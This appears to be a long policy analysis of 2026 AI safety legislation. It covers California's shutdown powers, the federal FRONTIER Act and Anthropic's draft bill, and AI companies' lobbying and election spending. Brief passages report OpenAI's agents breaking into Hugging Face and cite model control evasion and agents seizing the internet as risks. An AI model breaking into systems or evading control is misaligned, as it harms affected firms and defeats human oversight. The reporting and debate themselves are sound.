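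Anthropic also tried to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine. Developers would pay into a state-run fund, and officials would rate evaluators on their reasoning and their record of finding risks. The state could then require a company to use a highly rated evaluator, or assign one by lot or rotation. Under most audit laws the company picks and pays its auditor, so this is a real concession. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) adds that evaluators would get about as much access as a bank gives its external auditors.

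Some early reports said that Anthropic opposed kill switches, including a Reuters story that CNA published as *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Reuters later changed the line. Rozen's updated version, *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie que les tribunaux devraient pouvoir*, reports Anthropic as saying that a requirement to be able to disable whole models could give officials a false sense of security. Newsom had used almost the same phrase when he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic does think that every frontier developer should be able to shut its models down quickly.

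OpenAI made the fair technical point that once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot shut it down. OpenAI therefore wants to divide the duties among developers, companies that rent out computing power and companies that use the models, according to what each controls.

Newsom published the resulting recommendations on November 18, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They go beyond both companies' offers. The state would set baseline safety standards and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a developer failed to act. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that such an order would stay in force while the company appealed. Anthropic's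 proposal would require the state to persuade a judge first, which would also protect developers from hasty orders.

Developers would also have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most critical incidents. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the progress on issues such as independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The article does not quote him on the shutdown power.

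### Why the companies moved

The break-in at Hugging Face clearly shaped OpenAI's request in August, since OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that closely matched what its own models had done. The break-in also increased political pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna demanding that developers of AI that breaks the law face "liability or criminal sanction." A company that expects such rules has good reason to propose a monitoring duty it can accept. But the break-in cannot explain the earlier steps, because OpenAI backed the Illinois audits before it disclosed the incident, and Anthropic had proposed in June that governments be able to block dangerous models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*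 reported.

OpenAI attributes its shift to its models becoming more capable. Its conduct partly supports this. In August it paused some work on Astra, an unreleased model, after deciding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Pausing work costs a company money, while endorsing a bill does not. But OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability bill is harder to reconcile with growing worry about its models, since that bill would have weakened one of the reasons for developers to be careful. Anthropic's record fits the explanation better. In 2025 it asked for "light-touch" transparency rules while predicting that powerful AI could arrive by the end of 2026, so it makes sense that it wanted stronger rules by then.

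Both companies were also expected to go public, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. Investors may prefer one predictable set of rules, and a company whose agents have just broken into another firm has a reputation to repair. Philip Morris valued regulation partly for that reason. But beyond the timing, there is little evidence that the planned offerings influenced the companies' positions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 well before its offering was close, and telling a governor that courts should be able to halt its main product is unlikely to reassure shareholders. Anthropic's October letter became public because Politico obtained it, which also counts against the idea that it was written for investors.

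Some observers suspect that OpenAI wants to burden its rivals. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that the August request "pushes more costs" onto smaller developers. OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that large companies could bear such costs more easily. But SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI wants federal safety rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories." A start-up would not pay these costs unless lawmakers later lowered the threshold.

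The rule could still burden large rivals that spend less on safety. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," and once it has paid for them, it gains if competitors must do the same. A Google DeepMind employee, quoted in Business Insider and then in The Next Web, thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" A developer needs a rule that binds its competitors whether it sincerely wants to be careful or only wants to slow them down.

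OpenAI says it wants to set the pattern for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology interprets its plan as writing the state laws into a federal law and then preempting the states. OpenAI's goal explains why it wanted New York to copy California and why it dislikes anything beyond the common core. It explains the August request less well, because a stricter SB 53 would no longer have matched New York's law. OpenAI has since said that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place." Anthropic also hopes to influence Congress, but it gains from stricter state laws because they raise the standard a federal law would have to meet.

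The timing of OpenAI's endorsements suggests hedging. It supported SB 53 after the governor had signed it, and the four September bills after they had passed the legislature, when opposing them would have achieved little. But OpenAI wrote in favor of SB 1119 at the end of August, and nobody had forced it to ask for a stricter SB 53, although Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks. Hedging probably best explains OpenAI's conduct up to the early summer of 2026. After that, the break-in and Astra's abilities also seem to have changed some of what the company wanted. Hedging explains Anthropic's support less well, because it usually came earlier, while a bill could still fail.

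### Whether the laws were too weak to oppose

A less flattering explanation is that the companies changed little and supported these laws because the laws were weak. According to Anthropic, SB 53 mostly required what leading developers already did. The Illinois audits do not start until 2028. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already told two members of Congress it was building shutdown mechanisms when it offered in October to accept compulsory ones. A rule that requires what a company was going to do anyway lies below its opposition point, and supporting it earns the company some goodwill without changing its plans.

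But a weak bill was not enough to win OpenAI's support in 2025, when the company declined to support SB 53 even though the law would have burdened it very little. The companies that opposed the bill feared that stricter rules would follow, and they were right about that. Illinois added audits within ten months, and Newsom's November recommendations would bring back outside audits and shutdown rules from the bill he had vetoed. It is not yet clear whether the rules will become "onerous", since most of the stricter duties are not in force. The companies also seem willing to accept more than before, because both supported audits in Illinois after California had dropped them to placate the industry.

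Anthropic's latest proposals are harder to dismiss as undemanding. They would let evaluators it did not choose examine its unreleased models, and a judge could then stop the company from using those models. OpenAI has accepted disclosure, audits, and shutdown mechanisms that it would operate itself, but in California it has not accepted a stop order from anyone else. OpenAI's Lehane told the Guardian in August that a national safety law should include a way to pause development, so the company may object less to stop orders than to letting states issue them. California's legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law."

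## Federal AI bills: who may stop a model and which state laws survive

The federal government stopped two frontier models five months before Newsom published his plan to let California stop models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everybody rather than trying to sort its customers by nationality.

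Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Commerce used its power over exports. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of that power against a particular frontier model. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

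Members of both parties demanded to know the order's legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At the end of June, Commerce withdrew the order but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate." Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

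The think tank LawAI called the June order a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that it made legislation urgent, whether or not the order was wise. After June the government was clearly intervening in frontier models, and Congress argued mostly about two clauses, one on who may issue a stop order and one on preemption of state laws.

### Audits in exchange for a freeze on state laws

The technology industry had first sought preemption while offering little in return. A clause in a 2025 budget bill would have frozen state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money.

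On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and, every six months, hire licensed auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems. Breaking the rules could cost $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states could not regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Both the audits and the limit on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

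Many state lawmakers disliked the trade. In a letter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 of them from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize" the freeze in court against other state measures. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill had died after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed." Fiefia later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

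The sponsors soon split the draft into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The safety rules became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill would put developers in three tiers, and each tier would also have to meet the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
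|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

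A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter the upper tiers. One that spent $5 billion on a very powerful model and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, where neither a safety framework nor an outside evaluator is required. It might need an evaluator more than any other developer, since it would have no customers to notice problems.

The evaluators would do more than Illinois's compliance auditors by judging whether the company has reduced its risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license them, and would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of the law's passage. Licensed evaluators would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of willful misconduct. The immunity would help attract evaluators to risky work but remove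 one reason for them to be thorough.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes the bill for giving the under secretary many duties but hardly any office to carry them out. The June draft had included $300 million over three years for an existing Commerce Department office to oversee developers.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from the model's help with a weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without real human oversight, or from the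 model evading control.

The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment and lasting up to 45 days. The secretary would have to notify the company first unless the danger were too close to allow it. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing. Commerce itself would hold the hearing and would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would need written reasons and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a fresh finding.

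Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order before a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Commerce could therefore have imposed and lifted a suspension as long as the 19-day one in June without having to show a judge its evidence. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a hard standard for a company to meet.

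Few companies would ignore such an order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, while a company that barely qualified as very large would take in about $4.6 million a day on average. Managers who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

In return, the bill would protect developers by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue an official who tried another way. It is unclear whether this would have prevented the June order, because the administration could have justified it as keeping a sensitive technology away from foreigners, which is a somewhat different reason from preventing a catastrophe.

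Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as referred to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The House had not voted on it by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, as HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) notes. The bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

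A rival Senate bill seems to have stalled over a similar power. Newsquawk relayed a report by the news service Punchbowl that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. They reportedly disagreed over whether it should rely on compulsory risk disclosure or give Commerce continuing injunction powers. On September 10, Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who called the three senators' bill the only option with a chance before 2027 and expected it as early as the following week.

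### Which state laws would survive

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules for AI developers on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. States could still protect children, control their own purchases of AI, regulate the businesses that use it, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

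This preemption clause is narrower than the freeze in the June draft, but it has no expiry date. It also covers more companies than the bill's own duties, which start at 10²⁶ operations, because it protects any company that builds an AI model. A state therefore could not require a smaller developer to report on catastrophic risks, even though federal law would not require such a report either.

Stop orders are not among the three subjects, and the clause making emergency orders the only route applies only to federal officials. The shutdown power that Newsom's November recommendations would create could therefore probably survive the bill as introduced, although most of SB 53 would not.

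On November 19, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The election probably helped her, since Democrats no longer had to accept whatever preemption a Republican House would pass.

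Courts would have to decide what "stricter" means. Suppose a federal law required incident reports within 15 days and a yearly outside evaluation, while a state required reports within 72 hours and no evaluation. If a court compared the laws clause by clause, the state's deadline would survive, and developers would have to meet both sets of rules. If it compared them as a whole, the state law would look weaker and probably be preempted. Comparing clause by clause would leave companies with much of the patchwork of state rules they complain about.

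The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting the patchwork of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so nearly the whole figure depends on his assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also predates these bills and is a poor guide to a clause that covers three subjects and mostly affects a few very large companies. Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, argues more convincingly that conflicting state rules on matters such as age verification are hard on small businesses. But the FRONTIER Act would not help with that problem because it would leave state rules to protect children in place.

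The administration is acting without waiting for Congress: in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

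### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) proposed terms for a federal law in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover the laboratory with no sales. Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates research in ways that make the other three worse.

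The framework lists options for giving an agency the power to stop a model. The agency could act if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. It could also act if the company, in its risk assessment, or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might fine the company, forbid new releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

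Under the framework, Congress should not preempt state laws unless it passes a federal law that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework."

According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June 2 blueprint already proposed the "reverse federalism" that Lehane promoted in July. That approach would have given the country rules that leading developers already accepted, such as publishing safety frameworks, while Anthropic was asking for more than any state then required.

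Anthropic then turned its framework into a bill. It had shown the draft to a few congressional offices by September, and Politico published it on October 16. The details in the last column of the table come mainly from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October |
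|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The secretary of commerce, with court review only of final orders | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks |
| On what grounds | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Missing or flawed evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent risk with the same thresholds, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control |
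| Who picks and pays evaluators | The developer hires one that Commerce has licensed | The developer hires one, possibly licensed, with pooled or public money as an option | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Other federal agencies | Cannot act on the same grounds | Not covered | Cannot suspend a model |
| State laws | Overrides three subjects | Overrides only what a strong federal law covers | Overrides the same three subjects, and apparently state stop orders |

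The thresholds for harm are almost the same as in SB 53. The main differences are who has to be convinced and how independent the evaluators are. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, as under the FRONTIER Act, but Commerce would then have to make its own case to a judge.

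### The backlash

The reaction was harsh and came mostly from people who had wanted Anthropic to succeed in Washington. Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act even though the summer's incidents had made stronger rules easier to pass. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, called the draft "exactly the type of bill" he had warned against, one that would use the last months of a Republican Congress to override state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement.

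Nathan Calvin of Encode said parts of the bill made him "viscerally angry." His most serious charge was that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. State courts have general powers to order a defendant to stop endangering the public. For catastrophes caused by AI, the draft seemed to replace these powers with a federal process in which the Commerce Department had to explain in detail why no milder measure would work. Nobody knows how far the state courts' powers reach when the danger comes from an AI model, so it is hard to measure what would be lost. But Calvin is right that a bill meant to let the government order a model stopped should not remove the closest existing power to do so.

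He also objected to how the judge would weigh the case. The draft would have the judge consider the harm that a stop order would do to the developer, its users and the public, without mentioning the harm of leaving the model running. If a day's suspension costs C, and the model has a daily chance p of causing damage D, then stopping it is worthwhile when

p × D > C

If C is $5 million and D is the draft's minimum of $1 billion, the chance has to be above 1 in 200 a day. If D is $100 billion, it only has to be above 1 in 20,000. The draft takes some account of the left side, because the judge would already have found an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage. But it draws attention only to the right side, and a judge who followed it closely might give too little weight to the very large disasters that Anthropic says it fears most.

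By the standard in Anthropic's own June framework, the draft also should not have overridden any state law. Alex Bores, a New York politician who criticized the draft, pointed out that it was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than state laws, for example on internal use of models and on how quickly developers must report incidents.

The federal draft also clashed with what Anthropic was saying in California. It leaked the day after the company asked Newsom for court-ordered stops, and it would apparently have taken the power to order them away from every state. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants states to have that power only until Congress gives it to a federal court, but the company had not told Newsom's critics or its own that this was the plan.

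Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, was more favorable. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with doing more than other frontier developers had. He thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving evaluators continuing work and better access to information. But he found it "kind of wild" that the government would not license evaluators. He warned that without licenses, they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

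Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days that the company would revise the preemption language, which was "not precise enough," and that the draft was never meant to include everything Anthropic wanted. thezvi reprints his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wanted to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended narrow preemption as normal, citing nuclear safety, and pointed out that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a bill that limits neither state nor federal regulation.

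*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the promised changes. Mowshowitz was not satisfied. A company usually asks for more than it expects to get, so he took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would accept something weaker still. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework for offices that had asked for a translation. That is plausible too, but it does not explain why the draft left out the framework's condition for preemption.

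### A power that a government could abuse

The best reason for limiting stop orders is that an administration could use them against a company it dislikes. Anthropic has more cause to worry than most. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon, and the Defense Department labeled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. The export order, with its brief and unexplained letter, followed in June.

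The FRONTIER Act would do little to separate the power to suspend a model from politics. The president can fire the secretary of commerce at will, and the secretary would appoint the under secretary. Trump fired a nuclear regulator in 2025, even though nuclear regulators have more formal independence. A hostile secretary could suspend a company's best model for 45 days just as a competitor released its own, then let the order lapse before any court could review the evidence.

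Bullock thought this danger might justify Anthropic's draft being weakest on emergency orders and rulemaking, because a president could most easily abuse those powers. But Mowshowitz concluded from the same facts that Anthropic feared having rules enforced against itself more than it feared that the government could not enforce them against everyone.

Fear of abuse by the federal executive is a good reason to involve a judge early, but a much weaker reason to let evaluators certify themselves or to override state courts, which the president does not control. If anything, a company that distrusts the federal executive should want states to keep some power, although it would then face fifty governments that might act against it instead of one.

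The June framework included a compromise that neither bill seems to have adopted. In an emergency the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. If that period were a week, the government could stop a model that was about to do great harm, and a company targeted only because it had displeased the president would lose seven days of sales instead of 45. A drawback is that the judge would have to decide a technical question very quickly, though an evaluator who already knew the model could help.

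Anthropic has asked for safeguards on this power since June, and its own experience makes the concern believable. But the company did not exit over the June order, which came with no such safeguards. It disputed the reasons for the order but obeyed it the same day.

### Pausing or banning the most advanced AI

Some members of Congress want to go much further than any of these bills. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed that the government certify new models before release. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason reported in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.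 Reason's main objection is that the list of precursors would cover models people already use.

The bill has not become law, and it is much harsher than a stop order. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act ends when the danger does, so a developer can expect to get its model back. A ban would end the most ambitious part of the business, the part that led many investors to put money into these companies. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. Even that would go well beyond Anthropic's framework, under which developers should test for automated research and report it.

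The developers have said they could accept some slowing down. In August OpenAI's Lehane said that a national law should include a way to pause. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development because he feared that AI agents working together might seize "the entire internet" within a year, perhaps within six months. Trump dismissed such calls as coming from "negative forces," and the White House Accord that developers signed with him later in September was voluntary.

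Neither company's federal proposal contains a general pause. Cimino said that Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. That may be true, since a pause is hard to write into law. Congress would have to define what counts as development, decide who may end the pause, and find a way to check that nobody is secretly training a model. But a general call to slow down puts little burden on a company until somebody drafts a clause that the company would have to obey, and the draft bill Anthropic had before Congress in October contained no such clause.

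## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies

AI companies' spending on lobbying and elections is some guide to what they care about. Since 2025 they and their investors have spent heavily, sometimes on opposite sides of the same question.

### Federal lobbying

Companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government each quarter. The table gives the 2026 figures in millions of dollars.

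| | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 3.75 |

The figures for Meta come from Fortune (2026), Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Most of the growth in lobbying spending is at the two younger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. By June, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025, Quartz (2026) reported, and OpenAI had never spent $1 million in a quarter before 2026. Meta's third-quarter total was barely above the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier. Meta also lobbies on privacy, trade and online safety, so outsiders can't tell how much of its spending went to lobbying on AI.

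POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The amounts in the companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different legal definition of lobbying from the other two.

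In its filing, Anthropic listed the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, the chip export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, and the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data center developers pay for the electricity their sites use. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. A bill's appearance in a filing does not show whether the company supports it, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

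### Three sets of political groups

Much more money went into the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Meta's committees | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Meta | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others |
| Raised | $125 million by early 2026, by its own count | $65 million, of which $25 million went back to Meta | At least $80 million |
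| Spent | At least $54 million | Up to $40 million | Over $63 million |
| Wanted | One national set of rules in place of state laws | Fewer and more uniform state rules | Stricter oversight |
| Targets | 48 congressional candidates to support, one to defeat | State races, including in California, Texas and Illinois | 17 congressional candidates to support |

The spending totals for the two national groups come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's fundraising total is less certain because its main committee's official filing showed only $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The rest may have gone to its affiliates, one of which does not have to name its donors.

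Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, but he and his wife gave the super PAC $25 million of their own money. Its nonprofit arm announced a $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025). The super PAC planned to run election advertisements on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if they didn't mention AI (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

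Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead Public First. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's share is about seven times what it spent on registered lobbying in nine months. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its donations must not go toward elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, since Anthropic's money can pay for staff and issue advertising while other donors pay for campaigns. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to persuade conservatives to support AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

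These sums are small compared with what the donors have at stake. If Leading the Future's $54 million raised the chance of defeating a set of rules by one percentage point, it would pay off as long as the rules would cost the donors more than $5.4 billion. OpenAI alone is seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. So even a very expensive campaign shows only the donors' opposition point and can't be used to infer their exit point.

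### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group announced its campaign against him in November 2025, while the act was waiting for Governor Hochul's signature, and called the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws." It ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the group's donors.

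Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts the total from all AI groups at over $27 million. Micah Lasher beat Bores in the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, by about 39 percent to 35.

The result is weak evidence that the $8 million caused Bores's defeat. His allies outspent Leading the Future by about two to one. Lasher had the support of Hochul and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores by making him better known. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take cues from the AI companies on either side.

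The group probably also wanted to frighten other politicians. It was copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent over $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Six House members still sponsored the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, so the campaign against him did not scare every lawmaker. Any legislators who quietly dropped a bill because of it left no record, so nobody can count them.

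The group also lost support over the campaign. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman canceled a second donation of $25 million. He wrote in an internal message, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, that the group "keeps reflecting on the company." Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

Both national groups then largely avoided close races. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future won at least 39 of its 48 races and Public First won 10 of its 17, but these rates are hard to compare because Leading the Future picked many candidates in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that when committees tied to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican in trouble, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina,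 she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

### Meta's refund

Meta also pulled back. In July and August, its two largest committees returned $25 million of the $65 million it had given them. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* reports that a spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain further.

Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, took the refund as evidence that political power was shifting away from opponents of regulation. He may be right, since AI was becoming less popular all summer. But state races are cheap, and Meta may also have given the committees more than they could use. The larger one had spent only about $329,000 of its $45 million by the end of 2025, according to *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026). The refund is poor evidence that Meta now minds regulation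 less, because the company kept spending as much as before on lobbyists in Washington.

### What companies asked for less publicly

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to regulate AI. Two years later, when the White House invited comments on its AI plan, OpenAI asked it to override state laws and replace them with a "purely voluntary" national framework. Google and Meta also asked for preemption of state laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. These submissions were public but got far less attention than Altman's testimony.

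Trade associations sometimes ask for things that their members avoid requesting themselves. Anthropic's submission did not mention preemption, but TechNet, an association it belongs to, proposed a freeze on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. When Congress considered the ten-year freeze in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive publicly called it "far too blunt an instrument." A company does not control its association, so TechNet's proposal does not prove that Anthropic secretly wanted a freeze.

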